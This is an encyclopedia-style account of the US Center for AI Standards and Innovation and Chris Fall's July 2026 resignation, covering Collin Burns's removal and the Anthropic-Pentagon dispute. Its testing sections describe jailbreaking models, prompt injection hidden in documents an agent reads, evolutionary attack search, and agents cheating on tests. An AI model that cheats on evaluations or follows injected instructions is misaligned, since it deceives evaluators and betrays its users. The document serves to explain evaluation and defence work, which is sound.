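# Chris Fall's resignation as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, July 2026

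## What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is, 2023 to early 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests the most capable AI models, mainly for abilities that could endanger national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

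The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has no power comparable to that of the agencies that approve drugs or certify aircraft, though headlines tend to call it America's AI safety agency. It tests a company's model only with the company's agreement, and it cannot keep the model off the market if the results are alarming.

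### Founding and the first agreements

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the direction of President Joe Biden, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute was one product of the executive order on AI that Biden issued that year. Its task was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI and to study the risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024).

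That release announced the institute's first agreements with AI companies, which were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with each company on ways to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. It also planned to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Access before release is more valuable than access afterward, because the company can still fix a weak safeguard before outsiders find it.

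A memorandum of this kind is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that stopped handing over its models would break no law. The arrangement grew out of voluntary promises that leading developers had made to the Biden administration, and it has remained voluntary.

### How the center tests a model

According to slides dated 27 March (NIST, 2026), the memoranda provide for privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. The center needs the waiver so that its staff may "jailbreak" a model, or find inputs that get past its built-in refusals.

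Developers often supply a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release announcing agreements with three more companies. They do this because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain the knowledge. Testers can use the reduced-safeguard version to find out what the model can do, and attack the ordinary version to find out how much protection its refusals give.

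Evaluators then test the model on sets of tasks. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. The national security tests look for "dual-use" capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, meaning skills that would help attackers as well as researchers and defenders. For biology, one question is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone developing a bioweapon. That phrase comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of the center's work in detail.

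Other agencies have much of the expertise these questions require, so the center chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government may take part in a test. The center's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with companies also allow work in classified settings.

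The center has also built tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an agent will read, and the agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. To measure this, the staff built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. Another system uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks. It tries many, keeps and varies those that work best, and records how much effort it takes to break a given model. The center uses this method because, according to NIST's slides, a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks often makes a model look more robust than it would be against an opponent who adapts.

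Evaluators cannot judge a model by its test scores alone. A model's performance depends partly on its "scaffolding", the software that supplies it with tools and information, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. The Institute for Progress says they must also read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Agents also sometimes cheat on tests, a problem the center has published research on. A small office is short of the skilled staff and time that this work requires.

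The company receives the results in confidence and can use them to strengthen its safeguards. Findings also go to national security agencies through the task force, but the public has no right to see them. The center has published assessments of some models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and draft guidelines for people who run evaluations. But by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

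### What the center cannot do

Transformer notes that no statute sets out the center's responsibilities and that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and uses it to set national standards. CAISI can run similar tests on AI models, but the company or another part of government decides whether to act on the results. The Commerce Department has its own powers over technology, such as the export controls it applied to two Anthropic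 models in June 2026, but the center does not exercise them.

Its instructions come instead from the executive branch. The most detailed are in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which name NIST. They cover tests for national security risks, the study of Chinese models and help for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. The Institute for Progress notes that even this plan is worded as "should" rather than "shall", so its recommendations are not binding.

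Several bills would make the center's position more secure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced plans to make its work permanent, MeriTalk reported. House bill 8516 would direct NIST's head to establish the center by law, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. Draft language from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether the center should leave NIST and become an agency of the Commerce Department, and what additional authority it should have. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but would not in itself let it stop a model release. According to Transformer, the committee's bill would let the center continue its current work with more stability and a little more money.

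### The renaming of June 2025

The institute existed at the discretion of the executive, so a new president could change it. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the institute had no part in an AI summit in Paris early that year. By late May the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The article also reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

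Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, which dropped the word "safety", on 3 June. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained of years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an inaccurate description of the institute, because it had never regulated anyone and companies had volunteered the models it tested.

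The mission did change, though. The institute had set out to address the risks of advanced AI in general. According to Lutnick's statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses the same wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". The list includes two other duties that would have looked odd in the old institute: checking adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden features that give an outsider control, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

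The center stayed inside NIST, as Burkhardt (2025) told the agency's advisory committee a week later in *NIST Announcements*. It continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for vulnerabilities. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described an office that would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while continuing to evaluate its safety. Some senior technical staff also stayed. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom the Biden administration had made head of AI safety, still held that position in mid-2026.

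Observers disagreed about how big the change was. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece posted by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The March 2026 slides support Carvao's view of the center's purpose. Of the five focus areas NIST lists there, two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, one concerns competition with China, two concern security, and none mentions safety. But the slides also describe cyber, biological and chemical testing similar to the old institute's, so MacKenzie was right about the daily work.

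### Money and staff

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Transformer and the Institute for Progress put the center's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because they include half of a $10 million federal Technology Modernization Fund loan that the center is spending over two years. Using that figure, Transformer says the UK institute's funding is almost six times the center's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, and they differ only on whether to count the loan.

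Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center. The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 40 people at most, if the center spent nothing on computing time or contractors.

The think tank estimates that a minimal version of the center, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out everything in the Action Plan would take $84 million. Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $27 million for the center. At a House hearing in January 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte has put the need at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards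 and Innovation* page.

### Who led it before April 2026

The Commerce Department chooses the director. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the first director and Elham Tabassi of NIST the chief technology officer, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Kelly came from the White House, where she had advised Biden on economic policy. Her job was to manage the institute and coordinate its work with NIST, the rest of the department and other agencies.

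Appointing the center's director is much simpler than appointing the head of NIST, whom the president nominates and the Senate must confirm (Axios, 2025). Because no statute creates the post of center director, it does not require Senate confirmation, and the department can appoint or remove a director quickly.

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about a year after her appointment and just over two weeks into Trump's second term. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) said her departure left the institute's direction uncertain. The post appears to have been vacant for more than a year afterward. In June 2025, Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, listed the agency's leadership changes, which included new acting heads for several offices but none for the center. The March 2026 slides present Andrew Kane, the chief of staff, as the center's representative and name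 no director.

Some reports on Fall's resignation wrongly fill this gap with David Sacks, a venture capitalist. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, and *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* (张), on a Chinese financial news site, both state that Sacks led the agency before Collin Burns, who held the job briefly, and Fall. Sacks was the White House special advisor for AI and crypto, according to a Fortune photograph caption from September 2025. That position was on the president's staff, outside the Commerce Department and NIST, and he left it in March 2026. Newspapers called Sacks the "AI czar", and both articles use the same term for Fall in their headlines, which probably explains the confusion.

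## April 2026: Collin Burns is appointed and removed within a week

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. By 23 April it had replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Press accounts differ on whether Burns had already started the job, who decided to drop him, and why.

### Burns's research

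Burns came to the job from technical research, much of it on measuring what AI models know and can do. While at Columbia University, he helped write MMLU, which became one of the standard tests of language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented the test's 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly, while the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. They also found that the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

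He then did doctoral research at Berkeley on making language models "honest, interpretable, and aligned", according to the introduction to an interview, *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*. His best-known paper from that period, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), starts from the fact that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human mistakes even when it contains the information needed to avoid them. Burns and his colleagues looked for that information in the model's internal activity instead of in its answers.

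They turned each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it processed each. They then trained a small program to convert those numbers into a probability that the statement was true. They gave the program no correct answers, and trained it only to make the two probabilities in each pair add up to one, as they must if the statements contradict each other, and to avoid settling on 50-50. Averaged over five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. A similar program trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

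The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models still performed well, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the program reading its internal activity stayed above 80% accuracy. This kind of gap between what a model contains and what it writes is also why the center tests versions with weakened safeguards.

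At OpenAI, Burns studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weak model and typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. Changing the training to favor confident predictions raised that to nearly 80%. But no method worked consistently in every setting, and the results were especially poor on the task taken from ChatGPT's training.

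Burns had moved to Anthropic by June 2025, when *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) listed him among the company's researchers. The paper described a way to train a model on labels the model had generated itself, for tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Burns co-wrote two months before his appointment, comes closest to the center's own work. It describes a tool that searches for unexpected failures in a model. A user describes the kind of failure to look for, such as wrongly contradicting people. The tool writes several hundred prompts from random combinations of features, such as a topic or a style of wording, and a second model scores the responses. Features that appear in the worst responses become more likely in the next round, for up to about 20 rounds. The tool needs no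 access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers could use it on products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One of Anthropic's models, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

The center's evolutionary system for finding attacks on AI agents works on a similar principle. Burns therefore had direct experience with the problems his staff would face, though his published work was about models in general, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outside AI, he was known for solving Rubik's Cubes, and he set an official world record of 5.25 seconds in 2015.

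### Two accounts of his exit

Burns started at the center on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report based on people who spoke anonymously about private conversations. One source told the Post that officials had asked Burns to resign Thursday afternoon. Two people attributed the decision to concern about his time at Anthropic, and one of them added that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

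On that same Thursday Mitchell, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, published a milder version. Her sources said Burns was still in "onboarding" when the Commerce Department selected Fall. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell noted that hiring someone from Anthropic would have been significant given the company's dispute with the administration, but she did not report the dispute as the reason for the change or describe any White House role in it. When Fall resigned three months later, The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) repeated the onboarding account.

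In both versions, the Commerce Department chose Burns first and Fall replaced him within days. They differ on whether Burns had started, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, since a new employee can report for work on Monday and still be in onboarding on Thursday. According to a note on Mitchell's article, it "previously said that Burns would leave CAISI". That earlier wording suggests he had already joined, and the note does not explain why it was changed.

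The two accounts could also both be right about who acted. The department formally chooses the director, but the White House could have told it to choose someone else. The accounts differ more seriously on the reason. "A different direction" doesn't explain the decision, and the department had an obvious interest in making the episode sound routine. The Post's sources were anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge, but their version better explains the timing. If the department preferred Fall, it could have picked him before it hired Burns. A late objection from officials who hadn't known about the appointment would explain why it changed its mind so quickly.

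Two later reports offered no new evidence about what happened in April, so they do not independently confirm the Post's account. An Associated Press story on ABC News in November said the director "was hired and then fired within days", without naming him or giving a reason. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* repeated as fact the Post's account that Burns was removed after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

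### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

Anthropic, Burns's former employer, was fighting the government in court that week. The dispute had begun in negotiations over the military's use of Claude with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on 27 February, the company said that it supported all other lawful national security uses and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

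The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026), an article in Inc., describes the administration's argument that Anthropic was bypassing the government and the American people to make military policy decisions. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The administration had a point in principle, because Anthropic itself described the exceptions as limits on lawful uses. But the government could have bought from another supplier, and it went much further than that.

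On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department to label the company a "supply chain risk" and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. According to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, the government had never before publicly given an American company this designation. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Amodei said the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement and applied only to customers' use of Claude directly in Department of War contracts. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

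Anthropic brought two cases because the government had used two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the company. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's directive and the designation under one of the statutes while the case continued. Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found Anthropic likely to succeed on its claims that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, denied it due process and violated the law on how agencies make decisions. Her order did not require the military to buy from Anthropic or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting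 Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported the government's notice of appeal on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect.

Six days later a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and scheduled arguments for 19 May. But they thought the balance favored the government. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains what it needs, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). In the week of Burns's removal, one supply chain designation was in force, and a court had blocked the other and the wider federal ban.

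Neither the ban nor the label stopped agencies from hiring former Anthropic employees. Still, Burns would have led an office that had a testing agreement with the company while other parts of the government were trying to cut ties with it.

Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, made that position more sensitive. The model was so good at finding software security flaws that the company had given only about 40 organizations access. Masnick (2026) explained on the technology site Techdirt that these early users were supposed to find and patch weaknesses. He was unsure how much of the company's caution was marketing, and had heard from people in the industry that the model was useful but "not magical".

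The government was also divided over Anthropic. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was using Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Some officials therefore had reason to value a director with inside knowledge of Anthropic's models, though others were likely to distrust him because of that experience.

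### Reactions and what Burns did next

Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, publicly criticized the removal. Slashdot quotes him as writing that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face". Ball thought it obvious that the administration had dropped Burns because of his association with Anthropic, and called this "a dumb but predictable own goal".

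Ball had already taken a side in the dispute by condemning the Pentagon's treatment of the company. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reported that he saw in it a "death rattle of the old republic". By July he was working for OpenAI, and a senior Pentagon official had attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His explanation for Burns's removal matches what the Post's sources said, but his use of "obviously" suggests that he inferred it rather than heard it from someone else.

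Caution about the appointment was reasonable, because Burns would have overseen confidential tests of models from his recent employer and its competitors. But if Ball was right about the stock, Burns had already given up the most direct financial conflict. He had also just co-written a paper exposing failures in Anthropic's models and those of its rivals. The center had not treated a background at an AI company as disqualifying before. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI, though he left about three years before joining the institute. An ordinary conflict of interest would also have been apparent from Burns's résumé before he was hired. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration is therefore a more likely explanation for his removal than his industry background in general.

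Neither Mitchell's article nor Slashdot's summary of the Post includes comment from Burns or Anthropic on the removal. In July 2026, Burns's personal website listed four of his papers and his Rubik's Cube record, but no current employer.

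## April 2026: Chris Fall's background and appointment

The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to replace Burns. Fall, a neuroscientist by training, had spent most of the previous sixteen years managing research in or for the federal government, and had run a $6.3 billion science office in Trump's first term. His official biographies list no job at an AI company and no research on testing AI models.

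### Neuroscience, the Navy and the White House

Fall has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in neuroscience, both from the University of Virginia, and an MBA from Northwestern, according to the Department of Energy's *Dr. Chris Fall*. He held postdoctoral fellowships at the University of California at Davis and New York University, then joined the faculty of the University of Illinois at Chicago. He also worked for a computational neuroscience startup. *Chris Fall, Ph.D*, a profile from ORAU, a research nonprofit he later advised as a consultant, credits him with 24 peer-reviewed papers and describes his field as basic neurobiology and bioengineering.

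Fall moved to Washington in about 2010 for a one-year science policy fellowship, which took him to the Office of Naval Research. The office funds research, much of it at universities, and Fall described it as the first federal agency set up to do so. He told senators at his 2018 confirmation hearing that the Navy had "cleverly convinced" him to stay by sending him to visit an aircraft carrier at sea, according to the hearing's printed record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Donaldson, Evans, Fall and Simmons Nominations* (2019).

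Fall ran the office's international liaison branch from 2012 to 2013 and was deputy director of research from 2013 to 2014 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August 2014 the Navy lent him to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he served under Barack Obama and Trump until 2017. He oversaw defense programs there, and for about half the time he also led the National Security and International Affairs Division because it had no confirmed head. He then returned to the Navy and was briefly acting chief scientist.

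The White House job is the part of his career closest to the center's work. His team there coordinated science and technology policy for the intelligence agencies, homeland security, biosecurity and nuclear security. The center's TRAINS task force includes many of the same agencies.

### The Energy Department, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018 Fall became principal deputy director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) and ran the agency because it had no director, according to PPPL (2018), a federal fusion laboratory. ARPA-E helps turn promising energy research into commercial technology (American Geosciences Institute, 2018). Fall compared the agency to special forces and said his job there might be the coolest he would ever have. While he was in charge, the administration proposed merging ARPA-E and the Department of Energy's applied energy offices into a new office.

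Trump nominated Fall in May 2018 to direct the department's Office of Science, which is much larger. The office is the country's biggest funder of basic research in the physical sciences and supports work at more than 300 universities and other institutions. It also builds and operates large research facilities for outside scientists and is responsible for 10 of the department's 17 national laboratories. Ambrose (2018) reported in *DOE R&D Nominees Face Senate Committee* that the office had a budget of $6.3 billion and that both parties praised Fall at his Senate hearing. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was pleased that the president had picked a scientist.

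Despite the praise, his nomination expired along with several others when that Congress ended in January 2019 (Behrens, 2019, *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire*). Trump nominated him again, and the committee approved him again on 7 March, by voice vote (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2019, *ENR Advances Four DOE Nominees*). The full Senate later confirmed him. His appointment to the center needed no Senate vote and took only days.

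Fall had some involvement with AI at the Energy Department. At the hearing he named it as one of the department's new scientific priorities, along with engineering biology and exascale computing (supercomputers that can do a billion billion calculations a second). MITRE (2021), the research nonprofit that hired him afterward, wrote in a promotional announcement of his hiring that he had "played a key part" in the department's investments in AI, quantum science and synthetic biology, but did not explain what his part was. Funding AI research also differs from testing whether a finished model can help someone build a weapon.

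### MITRE and the months before the appointment

MITRE works mainly for the government, through six federally funded research centers. In December 2021 it made Fall vice president of applied sciences, a new position in which he led 1,100 engineers, scientists, analysts and clinicians. They worked in fields ranging from quantum computing, materials, synthetic biology and space to transportation, economics and government purchasing. The announcement of his appointment does not list AI among those fields. Fall also had an advisory or board role at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank that hired him as a vice president in October 2026, according to CSIS (2026).

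Fall stayed at MITRE for nearly four years, according to MeriTalk, which took the figure from his LinkedIn profile. That would mean he left in the second half of 2025. Bennet says three years, but the LinkedIn profile is probably more reliable because Fall would have supplied the dates himself.

What he did next is less clear. ORAU lists him as a consultant who had already left MITRE. Bennet writes that Fall was senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce immediately before taking over the center. The reports from April do not mention that job, and MeriTalk gives MITRE as his most recent position. If Bennet is right, Fall already worked for the department's leadership when it needed to replace Burns, which would help explain how it found someone so fast.

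### How well his experience fitted the job

Fall had managed far larger organizations than the center. The Office of Science's 2018 budget was more than 400 times the center's funding of about $15 million. But running a large funding agency mostly involves choosing and overseeing other people's research, while the center's staff build and run tests themselves. Much of the difficulty in that work is deciding whether a result can be trusted.

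Fall had worked in bioengineering and supervised research in synthetic biology, which would have given him a basis for judging whether a model's advice gave real help to a person developing a bioweapon. His biographies show no similar preparation for the cybersecurity tests, or for working out whether a language model's score reflects its full ability, a problem Burns had spent years on.

Transformer reported in July that the center was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano. Elizabeth Kelly, an earlier director, had also come from outside the field, having been an economic policy adviser.

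Transformer argued that the center had the right expertise but lacked "money, authority and influence". If that was right, Fall was a reasonable choice, and in some ways a better one than Burns. He knew how the White House coordinates policy among agencies, had held a Senate-confirmed post under Trump, and had worked with the national laboratories. None of his listed employers was a frontier AI company, so he also avoided the objection over which Burns reportedly lost the job. The weakness was that a director who cannot check the technical work himself depends heavily on his senior staff, and an office this small is vulnerable if even a few of them leave.

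### The announcement and its reception

The appointment became public on 23 April, the same day Burns lost the job. A Commerce Department spokesman told Mitchell that the department had selected Fall "to serve as the next Director". He said Fall had the scientific leadership needed to make America the world leader in evaluating frontier models and to advance technical standards that protect national and economic security. The department presented Fall as a scientist and manager, and made no claim about his knowledge of AI.

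About a week later, a NIST spokesperson confirmed Fall's role to MeriTalk by email. The Commerce Department gave MeriTalk the same sentence about scientific leadership that it had given Mitchell. Neither report includes a start date or length of term, or indicates whether the department considered other candidates after dropping Burns. Fall was in the job by 5 May, when NIST quoted him as "CAISI Director" in a press release.

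The choice of Fall itself drew little comment. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk quotes anyone outside the government on his qualifications, and the public argument at the time was about Burns. MeriTalk noted that Congress, particularly Representative Obernolte, was paying more attention to the center.

### Whether the department called the job temporary

When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official said the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither of the two reports of his appointment, Mitchell's and MeriTalk's, mentions this. The department called him the "next Director", without "acting" or "interim". NIST did not use either word in May, and MeriTalk described him that month as the center's "newly appointed director". Bennet repeated the official's claim the day after the resignation but offered no separate evidence.

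The official could still be right despite the missing word. The phrase "Next Director" doesn't specify a length of service, and Fall could have accepted the full title while agreeing privately to serve for a few months. His career makes such an arrangement more plausible, because he had already filled vacancies at the White House science office, the Office of Naval Research and ARPA-E. As a senior adviser in the department, he would also have been an obvious person to ask for help at short notice, and the rush to replace Burns left little time for a proper search.

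Still, the department did not describe Fall as a temporary director in April, although it had a standard way to announce one. In July it told Axios that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would be "Acting CAISI Director" and that it expected to name a permanent one within weeks. Had it said something similar in April, the companies, Congress and the center's own staff would have known that another change was coming. If there was an understanding that Fall would leave soon, it was private.

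### What he said about his plans

Fall's main public statement about the center's work appeared in NIST's 5 May release announcing the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. He called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. He said the agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

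This is consistent with NIST's traditional role as a measurement agency and suggests that Fall wanted the center to test more models. But the two sentences are so general that almost any director of the center could have approved them. Fall did not say which dangers he would test for first, how he would staff the additional testing, or whether the center would publish the results.

His 2018 testimony shows more about how he thought, although it concerned science in general and was eight years old when he took over. He told the senators that his priorities at the Office of Science would be those his superiors had already set. When Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, asked him how to stop intellectual property from leaking to foreign competitors, Fall said that in his personal view the answer was ultimately "to out-innovate and out-compete in science". He thought trade measures and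 other short-term steps worked less well because information moves so easily. He also suggested that the United States could put more intelligence resources into following basic science and technology abroad.

The last suggestion fits the center's task of assessing Chinese models. His doubts about trade measures are less consistent with the actions of the department he joined, which used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. But those controls served a different purpose from the one Gardner had asked about, so Fall's testimony is weak evidence of what he thought of them.

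## April to July 2026: what the center tested under Fall, and the halt to its public reports

Under Fall, the center announced testing agreements with three more AI companies and published assessments of two Chinese models. Between the two assessments, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its findings.

### The May agreements

On 5 May, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements let government evaluators test the companies' models before and after their public release and do related research. NIST also expected the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

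This is much the same access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2024, but the stated purpose has changed. The 2024 agreements were for safety research and included a role for the British AI Safety Institute. The May release puts national security first and does not mention the British institute. It cites the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan as the basis for the work.

The center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match. A spokesperson called them "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST summarized the new terms without reproducing the agreements, and its summary does not specify how long before release a company must hand over a model or how many it must provide.

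Less than a week later, the announcement disappeared. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the center's website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to her questions.

The most likely explanation for the missing announcement is a dispute inside the administration. That month *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating AI models. One of its anonymous sources called the resulting struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* treated the missing announcement as part of the same struggle. The release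 had called the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, which was close to the point in dispute. But no official confirmed that this was why the page came down. The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The public has seen few of the center's evaluations. All the 2026 model reports in NIST's list of the center's news are about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The center can therefore test them without the developer's cooperation and has no confidentiality agreement to respect.

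The spring report covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI evaluated it in April and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It then compared the model with three American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

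| Benchmark | Field | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
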